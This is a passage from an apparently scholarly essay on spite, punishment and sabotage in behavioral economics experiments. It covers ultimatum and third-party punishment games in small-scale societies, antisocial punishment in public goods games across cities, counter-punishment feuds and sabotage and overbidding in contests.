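The overall figure is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. Even if everyone in the top four populations had rejected a 10% offer, and 60% had done so in each of the remaining six, the average across the 15 would be just under 56%. The typical rate was probably lower than 56.5%, but rates clearly varied between societies. A proposer who knew the local rejection rates and wanted only to make money would have offered 10% in eight of the populations and 50% in two.

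Individual circumstances explain little of this variation. Differences between the populations' averages account for 34% of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept. Adding age, sex, schooling, household size, income and wealth raises the total to only 41.5%. People in populations with more schooling rejected higher offers, but schooling made little difference within a population.

The most revealing offer for studying spite is zero, because rejecting it costs the responder nothing and takes the whole stake from the proposer. A person with even a slightly negative w should reject it. Henrich and Henrich (2014), in *Fairness Without Punishment*, compared 34 responders in Yasawa with students at Emory University in the United States. All of the students rejected an offer of zero, but only 29% of the Yasawans did, and the rest let an anonymous neighbor keep everything. Purely selfish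 people would be indifferent, and about half would reject if they decided by tossing a coin. The Yasawans rejected significantly less often than that. Their proposers still offered 39% of the stake on average, and 35% in the dictator game, where responders could not reject.

At the other extreme, the *Supporting Online Material for Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) reports that 11 of 452 responders (2.4%) rejected every offer from zero up to and including half. Turning down an even split requires a w below −1, so these responders look most like people with a strong, constant wish to harm. Their share is close to the 1.7% of Czech students whom Staněk and colleagues classed as spiteful using a quite different test. Some of the 11 may have been confused or have objected to the whole exercise.

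### Punishment by a bystander

A responder who rejects a low offer may be taking revenge for being wronged. The third-party punishment game removes that motive because the punisher has not been wronged. Henrich and colleagues gave the first player a day's wage to divide with a second player, who had no decision to make. A third player received half a day's wage and could pay 10% of a day's wage to take 30% of a day's wage from the first player, again deciding in advance for every possible division.

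About two-thirds of third players paid to punish someone who gave nothing. The share was lowest among the Tsimane and the Hadza, at about 28%, and exceeded 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples of Kenya. At this price, spite would explain the punishment only if w were below −1/3. A person with such a w should also punish generous givers, since punishment could remove the full 30 from anyone who gave away up to 70%. But in every society, punishment became rarer as the gift approached half.

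Envy fits that pattern better than constant spite does. When the first player gives nothing, they have 100 and the bystander has 50, and punishing reduces the gap from 50 to 30. After an equal division, both have 50, so the bystander has nothing to envy. A bystander who wants to enforce a norm of sharing would behave in the same way, so we can't tell envy from norm enforcement by the punishment pattern alone.

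Populations that punished more as bystanders also gave more away in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them. Allowing for sample size and continent, Henrich and colleagues estimate that a population whose third players demanded 10 percentage points more on the second player's behalf gave about 3 points more as dictators (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.1). We would expect this if the punishers were defending a norm that people in their society follow themselves, and it is hard to explain by envy. But the estimate compares a dozen populations, not the individuals in them, so the punishers and the givers may be different people.

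A population's average dictator gift was much more weakly correlated with the lowest offer its responders would accept in the ultimatum game (0.14) than with the equivalent measure of third-party punishment (0.37). Henrich and colleagues suggest that people reject ultimatum offers partly to enforce a norm and partly to avenge a personal loss. Yamagishi drew a similar conclusion about individuals from his results with students.

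### Refusing more than half

Responders in six of the 14 non-student populations also rejected offers of more than half the stake, which Henrich and colleagues call hyper-fair, and did so more often as the offers grew. In two populations, about half or more of the responders would have refused the entire stake.

Spite explains rejections of over-generous offers very badly. Rejecting 70% costs the responder 7 and the proposer 3, which requires a w below −2.3. Rejecting 90% requires a w below −9. When the proposer offers everything, he ends up with nothing either way, so rejecting harms only the responder and no value of w can explain it. A dislike of being ahead would also have to be extreme. To reject 70% for that reason, a responder would have to mind each unit of her lead as much as losing 1.75 units of her own money.

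In the supplement, Henrich and colleagues looked for signs that people rejected high offers because they misunderstood the game, and found none. People with less schooling did not reject more high offers, and neither did people who had needed more examples before they passed the test. In interviews, players who had refused high offers could explain the rules correctly and gave reasons such as "it was too much, I cannot accept that much."

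Henrich and colleagues also argue in the supplement that players were not confused, because people did not punish hyper-fair divisions in the third-party game, even though it was harder to understand. This argument is weaker because punishment in that game did little or nothing to a first player who had already given nearly everything away, and even a confused player might have seen that it was pointless.

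David Tracer first described refusals of over-generous offers in Papua New Guinea. The Au and their neighbors the Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. In both groups, a person who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, owes a return whenever the giver chooses, and a large gift puts the receiver in a subordinate position. Henrich and colleagues argue that very generous offers made players anxious about the same consequences. Because the game was anonymous and played once, nobody could have collected the debt, so this explanation assumes that players brought a habit from ordinary life.

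The custom cannot explain every case. The supplement lists the average of the highest offers that people in each population would accept. This average was lowest among the Sursurunga, who live on another island of Papua New Guinea, at 84% of the stake. Accra, in Ghana, and the fishing communities of Sanquianga, in Colombia, were next, both at 88%. The Au were more willing to accept large offers than any of these groups. There must be another reason for the refusals in Ghana and Colombia, unless people there have a similar unease about gifts.

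One possible explanation is a strict rule of equal shares. Donna Bahry and Rick Wilson ran the game in two Russian republics, Tatarstan and Sakha-Yakutia, and found that about half of the responders in each would have refused the whole sum. They concluded that people there hold so firmly to an even split that they would rather have nothing than any other division. Some responders acted on this, and 8 of the 24 who actually received an offer above half rejected it. The pattern was fainter in Yasawa, where Henrich and Henrich found that 12% of responders would refuse an offer of 90% and 20% would refuse everything. Half was the only offer everyone there accepted. By contrast, none of the Emory students refused any offer above 40%.

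Heike Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues filmed groups of Chinese responders as they discussed which offers to accept. Some groups turned down favorable offers out of concern for the other side, others because they had not expected such an offer or disliked a particular number. Responders may also reject generous offers out of suspicion, since a stranger who gives away most of a day's wage might want something in return. Distrust of the experimenters is less likely in the 15-society study, because most of the experimenters had worked in these communities for years.

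Whatever their reasons, these people gave up large sums for some purpose other than making the proposer lose money. The same may be true of some people who reject low offers. A responder who insists on equal shares will turn down an offer of 20% of the money as well as one of 80%, and an experimenter who tested her only with the low offer might well have called her spiteful.

### The idea that punishment began as spite

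Frank Marlowe, who ran the games among the Hadza, argued in *More altruistic punishment in larger societies* (2007) that bystanders have more reason to punish in large societies, where people often deal with strangers whose reputation they don't know. In a 2011 abstract, reprinted by Bownds (2014), Marlowe and colleagues found that people in small societies are less generous in the dictator game but no less prone to reject low ultimatum offers. They called these rejections "spiteful" punishment and attributed them to anger. They argued that this sort of punishment is more universal than punishment by bystanders and is enough to explain how human cooperation began.

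The averages from the 2006 study offer some support. The figures below give the smallest share of the stake that punishers would leave unpunished, so a higher number means more punishment.

| Population | As the responder | As a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 24.4% | 10.3% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 6.5% | 5.0% |
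| Shuar (Ecuador) | 6.5% | 19.3% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 20.0% | 30.7% |
| Isanga (Tanzania) | 7.3% | 31.0% |
| Gusii (Kenya) | 38.0% | 41.0% |

The Hadza fit Marlowe's account well, and the Gusii, who number in the millions, fit it reasonably well. The Shuar do not, although the Shuar players came from a local group of only about 100. Henrich and Henrich warn that comparing the two columns directly could mislead, because a responder who rejects a 10% offer pays 1 for every 9 she removes, while a bystander pays 1 for every 3. Costly rejection by responders also does not look very universal, since few Tsimane, Shuar or Yasawan people rejected an offer when doing so would have cost them money.

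Marlowe's use of the word "spite" is a separate problem. A person who angrily rejects an unfair offer is retaliating, and the experiments by Blount and by Falk and colleagues show how much the reaction depends on who made the offer and why. In small communities, where the same people meet daily, a reputation for such anger may also bring better treatment later. Punishment that benefits the punisher in this way would not count as spite by the biologist's definition either. Marlowe's hypothesis is more plausible as a claim that cooperation began with people who fiercely defended their own interests, before anyone punished on behalf of others.

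Some theoretical work supports a role for real spite. UCLA's *Fairness 'can evolve through spite'* describes an evolutionary model, built by the philosopher Patrick Forber and a colleague, in which adding spite and the conditions that favor it could make fair behavior evolve. Such a model shows that the process is possible, but not that it happened. The results can also depend heavily on a model's details. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, reexamined two well-known models of how rejection could evolve and found that their results came mainly from an assumed bias in the mutations.

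Guala accepted that the games measure people's inclinations in a laboratory, but objected that they might reveal little about how small societies maintain cooperation. He saw no evidence that small egalitarian societies rely on costly punishment. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026) have since searched the anthropological record. Their coders read 3,961 passages about offenses and sanctions in 60 largely nonindustrial societies. They found punishment by someone other than the victim in about 94% of the societies and punishment by the victim in about 67%.

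This counts against the claim that victims' revenge is the more universal form. However, the passages came from searches for topics that included sanctions, the execution of justice and offenses against the state, and these topics favor public punishment over private quarrels. Ethnographers are also more likely to write about an execution than about a snub. Another finding supports Marlowe, since punishment by victims was less common in societies with more specialized roles and more political organization.

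Much of the third-party punishment in these accounts seems very different from the bystander's decision in the game. Among the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, the community chose an avenger after a killing. The Mbuti of the Congo Basin used ridicule and ostracism, backed by the opinion of the whole camp. Garfield and colleagues conclude that communities usually authorized punishment collectively, whereas in the game one person decides alone and in secret. It is impossible to tell from their texts whether the punishers really lost anything by punishing, or what they felt.

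*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024) reports recent fieldwork in Colombia that comes closer to everyday relationships. The researchers showed 496 people in four rural communities photographs of their adult neighbors. Each participant received 15,000 pesos, about $3, and could spend 1,000 at a time to remove 4,000 from any neighbor, who would never learn who was responsible. The price is a quarter of what the other person loses, the same as for rejecting an offer of 20%, so spite would require a w below −0.25. Unlike responders in the ultimatum game, the participants had not just received an insulting offer.

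Participants could each target up to 15 neighbors, but picked about two on average. In another game, where they could take a neighbor's coin and keep it, they took coins from between 41% and 59% of the people pictured. They were thus quite ready to harm their neighbors for profit, but much less ready to pay to harm them. When they did pay, they mostly chose people whom they or the community had named as selfish. Participants with a reputation for generosity did this about as often as those with a reputation for selfishness.

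## Punishing people who cooperate

When the Colombian villagers paid to harm a neighbor, they mostly chose someone with a reputation for selfishness. Players in public goods games also mostly punish people who contribute little. But some players pay to punish people who contribute as much as they do, or more. In several cities, students did this so often that allowing punishment did not make groups more cooperative.

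### One round with punishment

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the public goods game from the earlier example. Groups of four strangers stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In the rounds with punishment, players could give each of the others up to ten deduction points. Each point took 3 tokens from the player punished and 1 from the punisher. All four decided at the same time, and nobody learned who had punished them.

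Suppose that Anna contributes 20 tokens, Ben and Carla 10 each, and Dan nothing. The pool holds 40 and pays 16 to each player, so Anna has 16, Ben and Carla have 26 each, and Dan has 36. Anna now spends 3 tokens to take 9 from Dan. Dan spends 2 to take 6 from Anna, and Ben spends 1 to take 3 from Carla. Anna ends with 7, Ben with 25, Carla with 23 and Dan with 25. The six deduction points have cancelled the whole gain from cooperation, since the total is now 80, the same as if all four had kept their tokens and punished no one.

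Anna punished a free rider. Dan punished someone who had contributed more than he had, and Ben punished someone who had contributed the same amount as he had, so both men engaged in antisocial punishment.

Envy of a richer player cannot explain what Dan did, because whoever contributes less earns more before any punishment, and Dan was 20 tokens ahead of Anna. Spite could explain his choice if his w were below −1/3, but a person with a constant w that low would give as many punishment points as possible to all three other players, whatever they had contributed.

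### Sixteen cities

Students in every city punished free riders, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Antisocial punishment varied far more, from slight in Boston and Melbourne to heavy in Athens and Muscat. In some cities, students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders.

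The table lists eight of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, and Melbourne had the lowest contributions of all 16 cities. Heavy antisocial punishment therefore did not simply reflect an unwillingness to cooperate. Large gaps between cities appeared only when players could punish one another. In the game with punishment, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90, so ranking the cities by one nearly reverses their ranking by the other.

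Part of the reason is that punishment was less effective against free riders. In most cities, people who contributed less than average gave more in the round after being punished, but this response was much weaker where antisocial punishment was common. A free rider who expects to lose tokens whether or not he contributes has little reason to give more.

The same pattern held among groups. When groups had contributed equally in the first round, those that averaged one more point of antisocial punishment contributed 2.2 tokens less per person in later rounds, or 1.3 less when Herrmann and colleagues compared groups in the same city. The punishment may not have caused the whole difference, because participants in the cities with the most antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone was punished.

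A large replication confirms that groups in Europe usually do better with the power to punish. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated a 2006 experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. In each of 30 rounds, people chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Five of the laboratories reproduced the original result by every criterion the researchers had set in advance. By the last round, most people had joined the groups with sanctions, where they contributed and earned more. The results in Oxford and Warsaw were weaker but in the same direction.

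This replication provides little evidence about antisocial punishment because it was not designed to measure it and because people could leave a group in which others punished them unfairly. The researchers had planned sessions in Abu Dhabi, much closer to the cities where antisocial punishment was heaviest, but the pandemic forced them to drop that laboratory.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

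Herrmann and colleagues tried to predict punishment from each country's civic norms and rule of law. They measured civic norms with the World Values Survey, in which residents rate how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares on public transport. A country scores 10 if everyone thinks these things are never justified, and the countries in the study ranged from 6.91 to 9.79. The measure of the rule of law combined many indicators of the quality of courts, police and contract enforcement, and ranged from −1.23 to 1.96.

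The estimates come from a Tobit model, which assumes that each player has an underlying inclination to punish that shows up in the data only when it rises above zero. With both measures in the model, the inclination toward antisocial punishment was 0.74 deduction points lower for each additional point on civic norms and 0.62 lower for each additional point on the rule of law. For each measure, the predicted difference between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring countries is about two deduction points. Stronger civic norms also went with harsher punishment of free riders (0.37), but the rule of law was not significantly related to it.

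These estimates are less certain than they look. The regression used 19,850 punishment decisions, but civic norms and the rule of law vary only between the 15 countries. The standard errors treat each group of four as an independent observation, which probably makes them too small, and even then the coefficient for civic norms is barely twice its standard error. Antisocial punishment was also related to several other national characteristics, such as how individualistic a society is, and 15 countries are too few to separate the effects of characteristics that tend to occur together. A single pool of students also cannot represent a whole country. The experiment is strong evidence that the same rules can lead to very different results in different places, but much weaker evidence about why.

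Recent work suggests that norms could restrain antisocial punishment by leading people to punish those who punish cooperators. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025), bystanders in Britain and India could punish two people who had just played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In some conditions, the bystanders could then punish one another for their decisions. British bystanders heavily punished anyone who had punished a cooperator. In India, only bystanders who had failed to punish a defector received notably heavy punishment. Antisocial punishers therefore faced a greater risk of punishment by other bystanders in Britain, but a comparison of two countries cannot show that norms are the reason.

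### Who punishes whom

Dan contributed nothing, so nobody could have contributed less than he did, and any punishment he gives is antisocial by definition, even if his target also contributed nothing. Some of the correlation between antisocial punishment and low contributions could therefore come from free riders punishing other free riders.

Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalyzed the data from the 16 cities using the absolute amount each target had contributed. In no city did larger contributions attract more punishment. Each extra token contributed generally reduced the punishment a person received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens, but Riyadh and Muscat showed no significant relationship. People who contributed nothing mostly punished others who had contributed nothing, and punished full contributors less often. Low contributors were still more willing than high contributors to punish people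 who had given everything.

Antisocial punishers are more often free riders attacking other free riders than free riders attacking the most generous member of the group. Such a punisher need not be hostile to cooperation. He may be a hypocrite who wants others to contribute so that he can benefit, or he may be competing with the only people who earn as much as he does.

But the reanalysis does not explain away the main result. Andrews notes that Fu and Putterman found a similar pattern in 2018 when they counted only punishment of people who had contributed more than the group's average. In Riyadh and Muscat, punishment was unrelated to contribution, as we would expect from players with a constant negative w, but also from players who retaliated without knowing who had punished them.

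### Revenge and distrust

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the most likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most cities. Students did more of it after rounds in which they had been punished more themselves. The effect was clear in seven of the 16 cities and weakly significant in two others. Players who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them, and someone who had contributed little would naturally suspect the high contributors. Andrews's results suggest this was often a bad guess, because in many cities contributors were no more likely to punish than free riders. Some of the link between receiving and giving punishment may also come from quarrelsome groups, in which everyone does a lot of both.

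A game with a single round rules out revenge for earlier rounds. In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran one with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, and analyzed the choices of 360 of them. The amount of antisocial punishment was similar in all four countries, and the American and British students together punished cooperators slightly more than the Moroccan and Turkish students did. The researchers had expected more of it in Morocco and Turkey, because it had been heavy in Istanbul in 2008 and nearly absent in Boston and Nottingham.

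If students in Istanbul had a stronger desire to harm cooperators, it should have appeared in a single round too. The difference in 2008 may therefore have come from how players reacted to one another over ten rounds. However, each point in the later experiment removed only 2 tokens, so only players with a w below −1/2 would have punished out of spite. The samples were also small, with 80 to 106 students per country. Gächter and Herrmann had also found antisocial punishment in one-round games in Russia and hardly any in Switzerland, a difference that revenge for earlier rounds cannot explain.

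The experiment by Weber and colleagues also tests whether distrust leads people to punish cooperators. Herrmann and colleagues had suggested that people in collectivist societies, where social life centers on close-knit networks, might see anonymous players as outsiders and resent punishment from them more. In the World Values Survey, 20% of Moroccans and 14% of Turks agreed that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 5 or 6% in Britain and the United States. Students in Morocco and Turkey also contributed less, but they did not punish cooperators more, so distrust of strangers does not seem to produce antisocial punishment by itself. It might still make people quicker to retaliate after someone punishes them.

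Even in a one-round game, free riders may punish high contributors out of anger at what they expect to happen in that round. Players assign points simultaneously, so free riders who expect high contributors to reduce their tokens may punish them at the same time, as players in destruction games burn a partner's money when they expect the partner to burn theirs.

### Do-gooders and conformity

A free rider may also resent cooperators for making him look bad. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. The review *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021) connects antisocial punishment with other signs of hostility toward generous people. Others may refuse their help, dislike them for offering it or accuse them of showing off their virtue.

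Alternatively, people may punish whoever departs from what most of the group does. Where cooperation is rare, that person is the cooperator, which would fit the results from Athens and Riyadh. As cooperation becomes more common, antisocial punishment should fall if people punish nonconformity, but it may well rise if they punish those who shame them, because a defector stands out more among cooperators.

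Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments, with 544 and 495 adults, for *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. Each participant played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a different partner in each round. The partners were computer programs, shown with photographs of real faces. The programs cooperated in 60% of rounds for half of the participants and in 40% for the rest, and the instructions said in advance which behavior would be more common. After each round, participants could pay 1 to 3 points to deduct 10 to 30 from the partner.

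The researchers separated deliberate antisocial punishment from indiscriminate punishment by measuring how often people punished after both sides had cooperated, when they had no particular reason to punish. For example, if people punished in 5% of those rounds and in 12% of the rounds in which they had exploited a cooperator, the probability P of specifically antisocial punishment would satisfy P + (1 − P) × 0.05 = 0.12, so P would be about 7%. Herrmann and colleagues would have counted both kinds as antisocial.

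In both experiments, antisocial punishment was higher when most partners cooperated, the opposite of what conformity predicts. In the second experiment the partners could not punish, so neither revenge nor fear of punishment can explain the increase there. Cooperators' punishment of defectors was much more common throughout, and it also rose with the share of cooperators.

These results are strong evidence against conformity as the main motive, at least in pairs. They support do-gooder derogation only indirectly, because the researchers inferred embarrassment from the pattern of choices and did not measure it. The effect on antisocial punishment was also very small. Harming others cost so little that a w below −0.1 would have been enough to justify it. But spite with a constant w cannot explain the change, because w would not rise and fall with the number of cooperators.

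### Relative standing

Herrmann and colleagues also suggested that some players punish to get ahead, since each point costs the target more than the punisher. In a group of four, however, punishing doesn't change how far the punisher is from the group average. When Ben spends 1 token to take 3 from Carla, his earnings fall by 1 and the group's total falls by 4, so the average also falls by 1. He gains 2 tokens on Carla but loses 1 relative to each of the other two players. Wanting to get ahead therefore gives him a reason to punish her only if he is competing with her in particular, rather than with the group as a whole.

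*Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015) starts from the idea that rivals should punish the people who earn most. In a public goods game, those are the free riders. Rivalry can therefore explain why one free rider attacks another, and why Ben attacked Carla. It explains Dan's attack on Anna poorly, because she was already far behind him. Dan may enjoy widening his lead, but he could gain as much on Ben or Carla by punishing them instead, for the same price.

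### Carelessness under mental load

Some antisocial punishment may simply reflect poor attention. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, asked 256 students in Nanjing to remember a number while they played ten rounds in changing pairs. Half were given three digits and half eight, and they earned a bonus if they could still write the number down at the end. In the games with punishment, students with eight digits punished antisocially in 2.6 of the ten rounds, compared with 1.0 for students with three. Punishment of free riders hardly changed, with 73% of them punished in the eight-digit group and 76% in the three-digit group.

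Zhao and colleagues think tired players did not properly weigh the costs and benefits of punishing. If so, much antisocial punishment would be impulsive or accidental rather than planned. Alternatively, the load may have weakened the self-control that normally restrains hostile impulses.

Here too, the definition may account for some of the increase in antisocial punishment. Contributions fell faster under the heavier load, and when two players both contribute nothing, either one's punishment of the other counts as antisocial even though neither is cooperating.

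### When the target can hit back

In the experiments with 16 cities, players who wanted revenge had to wait for the next round and guess who had punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis made revenge easier in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008) by adding another stage to each round, in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish that person in return. He found that cooperators were then less willing to punish free riders, and that cooperation broke down.

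An earlier version of the paper, Nikiforakis (2004), gives details of the experiment at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London. In groups that stayed together, players contributed an average of 3.5 tokens out of 20 when nobody could punish and 8.4 when they could punish and hit back, though with punishment contributions fell steadily to 2.7 in the last round. In a control session at the same college, where players could punish but not hit back, the average was 14.8. In groups that changed every round, the paper reports that the ability to punish and hit back raised the average from 3.6 to only 3.8, although its session averages give 5.0 instead of 3.8. Both figures are well below the 10.4 in the matching control session.

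Players retaliated against 25 to 30% of punishments, usually with at least as many points as they had received. This stage ended the round, and players' identifying labels changed before the next one, so retaliating could not earn anyone a reputation for toughness. The retaliation therefore looks much more like revenge than strategy. Although most punishments went unanswered, the threat of retaliation was enough to discourage people from punishing free riders. In one group, three players contributed everything for most of the game while a fourth never gave more than 13. The three rarely punished him, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions sharply.

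In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), 336 students in York played a similar game for 15 rounds, some alone and others in teams of three who discussed each decision in an electronic chat. Two coders classified the reasons in the messages. Only emotional reasons, such as anger at having lost points, reliably predicted counter-punishment, or retaliation for being punished.

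Players also retaliated about as hard against people who had punished low contributors as against those who had punished high contributors. The average losses were 1.9 and 2.6 points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players seem to have reacted to losing points, without much regard for whether they deserved it. This helps to explain how punishing a free rider can lead to an attack on a cooperator, since the free rider can resent the person who fined him without disliking cooperation.

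Longer feuds are possible when players can keep retaliating. Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann let players add further stages of punishment for as long as they wanted. *Counter-Punishment, Communication and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reports that feuds were rare because players took care not to start them. They did this partly by punishing free riders less, and contributions declined. In a later experiment, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found no evidence that punishment raised earnings, even over 30 rounds.

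Andrighetto and colleagues thought that punishment in the laboratory provokes revenge partly because it comes without an explanation. They gave 192 students in Valencia fixed labels, so everyone could follow what each member did over 30 rounds. In some groups, players who punished someone could also request a particular contribution and give a reason for it. In others, anyone who retaliated had to write a message to the person they were punishing. Either kind of communication raised contributions and earnings. A person with a constant wish to harm would have no use for such messages, so this is another sign that much of the retaliation depends on how people interpret the first punishment.

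Retaliation does the most damage in the vendetta game of Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014). Two players each begin with some chance of winning a prize, and an attack by one can provoke the other to retaliate. In two-thirds of cases the players fought until they reached the worst possible outcome, although purely selfish players would have avoided such a feud. Large losses occurred even when an attack brought the attacker no immediate gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolle and colleagues reported that such outcomes were common whether the players started with equal or unequal chances, so feuds did not require envy of a rival with better chances.

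The players' negative emotions were an important part of why they attacked, and cooling-off periods reduced the aggression. A pause should matter a great deal to someone who is angry but not to someone with a constant negative w, because it changes neither the price of an attack nor the damage it does.

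## Sabotage and overbidding in contests

Players in the vendetta game had nothing to gain from continuing a feud. In a contest, the prize goes to whoever does best, so even a purely selfish player may gain by harming a rival. Harm in a contest is therefore evidence of spite only if a player does more of it than would have been profitable.

### How much sabotage pays

Suppose two workers compete, and the winner earns 96 more than the loser. Each worker's output is her effort, plus or minus up to 60 points of luck, minus the other's sabotage. If the two are evenly matched, one more point of sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 1/120, which is worth 96/120, or 0.8, to her. Let s points of sabotage cost her s²/20, so that each further point costs about s/10. She should add sabotage until the next point costs as much as it brings in:

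s/10 = 0.8, so s = 8

Her rival reasons the same way, so their sabotage cancels out. Each ends up 3.2 poorer, with the same chance of winning as before.

A spiteful worker also values winning because the rival loses 96. Each point of sabotage is worth 0.8 × (1 − w) to her. If both workers have a w of −0.25, each chooses 10 points, of which only 2 are due to spite. Karakostas and colleagues therefore subtracted the selfish level of sabotage in such tournaments and counted only the rest as antisocial. The rest averaged 15% of the maximum across the contests they pooled.

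### Sabotage for a prize

The costs and the range of luck in this example come from *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), an experiment with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. Groups of four stayed together for 30 rounds. One student acted as the employer and set the total wage and the gap between the winner's pay and the losers'. The other three chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage, and each point of sabotage lowered the output of both coworkers. For a selfish student, the best amount of sabotage is still one-twelfth of the pay gap.

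The figures in the last column below are approximate. Each is the sum of 5.7, the average at equal wages in Harbring and Irlenbusch's main condition, and the increase they estimated for that gap.

| Gap between winner and losers | Selfish best | Actual sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 48 | 4 | 10 |
| 96 | 8 | 11 |
| 144 | 12 | 12 |
| 192 | 16 | 14 |

Students sabotaged more when the prize gap was larger, but the increase was only about half as steep as it should be for selfish players. Spite toward rivals would make it steeper than for selfish players, because a negative w multiplies the selfish level of sabotage and so adds most when the gap is large. Students instead exceeded the selfish level most when the gap was small. Careless choices would produce this pattern, because nobody can choose less than zero, so mistakes raise the average when the best choice is zero or close to it.

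Sabotage at equal wages could not win a worker anything or reduce the coworkers' pay, but the employer lost 6 for every point of it. The average of 5.7 points cost a worker about 1.6 and the employer about 34, which would make sense for someone with a w of about −0.1 toward the employer. But the same workers also made an average effort of 24.9, which earned the employer about 75, while selfish workers would have made no effort. Some may have been loyal and others resentful, or some may not have thought much about either number.

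The main condition used neutral wording, in which workers chose "numbers A and B". When the instructions referred to employers, employees and sabotage, sabotage at equal wages fell from 5.7 to 2.3, although the difference was only weakly significant. The explicit wording may have made workers ashamed or helped them understand what the second number did.

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied a subtler kind of sabotage. In sessions of eight, 160 students addressed letters and stuffed envelopes for half an hour. Everyone then counted the envelopes in each of the other boxes and rated the quality of one of them from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier later did the same, to provide an impartial figure. Students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality.

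In some sessions, the best worker also won $25, and the students' reports helped decide who that was. A selfish student should have reported zero for everyone else, since lying carried no penalty and could only help. Fewer than half of the counts were correct, but students still showed a good deal of restraint, as only nine out of roughly 280 counts put a rival's output at zero. These sessions could not have revealed spite, because the selfish report was already the most harmful one possible.

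Another set of sessions tested spite much better, because the reports still affected everyone's pay but there was no bonus. A student could therefore reduce another's earnings at no cost and for no gain. Carpenter and colleagues found no significant difference between these sessions and others in which only the supervisor's assessment counted, so they combined the two. In the combined sessions, students credited one another with an average of 11.7 quality-adjusted envelopes, slightly more than the letter carrier's 11.1, and nobody reported fewer than five for anyone. However, the students were in the same room as the people they assessed and may have been kinder than anonymous players would be.

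### Sabotage for rank alone

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, removed the prize. In Rennes and Lyon, 585 students worked in groups of three that changed after each of ten periods. They earned €1 a period for decoding numbers into letters, however much they decoded, and then saw all three scores. In some sessions, they could pay 5 cents a point to lower a coworker's score. This didn't change the coworker's pay, and the coworker never learned who had done it.

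About 7% of participants sabotaged someone in a typical period. The figure was 14% when the screen showed a gold medal for the best worker and a donkey hat for the worst. Over all ten periods, 35% of participants sabotaged someone at least once without these symbols, compared with 51% with them.

No value of w can explain this, because the victims lost no money. Charness and colleagues also doubt that it was pure nastiness, since a nasty person would attack the lowest-ranked coworker as readily as the highest. That argument is weak on its own, because a malicious person might prefer a victim with something to lose. But participants mainly targeted whoever ranked immediately above them or had tied with them. Someone in last place who wanted to spoil another person's success would have attacked the leader, but participants in last place generally attacked the person in second.

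Revenge also explained some of the sabotage. Participants sabotaged more after others had sabotaged them, even though they had new coworkers by then and did not know who had done it.

In other sessions, participants could buy extra points for themselves, and about 15% did so in a typical period. Nobody had both options, so we don't know how many saboteurs would have been satisfied with raising their own score. Even without sabotage, one person can move up the ranking only if another moves down, so it is hard to distinguish ambition from ill will.

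### Spending too much to win

In many contests, players cannot reduce a rival's output, but they can still bid against him. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 by buying lottery tickets for 1 each, and a random draw picks the winning ticket. If both buy 25 tickets, one more raises the buyer's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth about 1, the price of the ticket, so selfish players should stop at 25.

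Real players usually buy many more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) found a median overbidding rate of 72% in the experiments it reviewed. At that rate, each player in the example would buy 43 tickets. Four selfish players competing for the same prize should spend 75 in total. Spending 72% more would bring the total to 129, which is more than the prize is worth, so the group would lose money.

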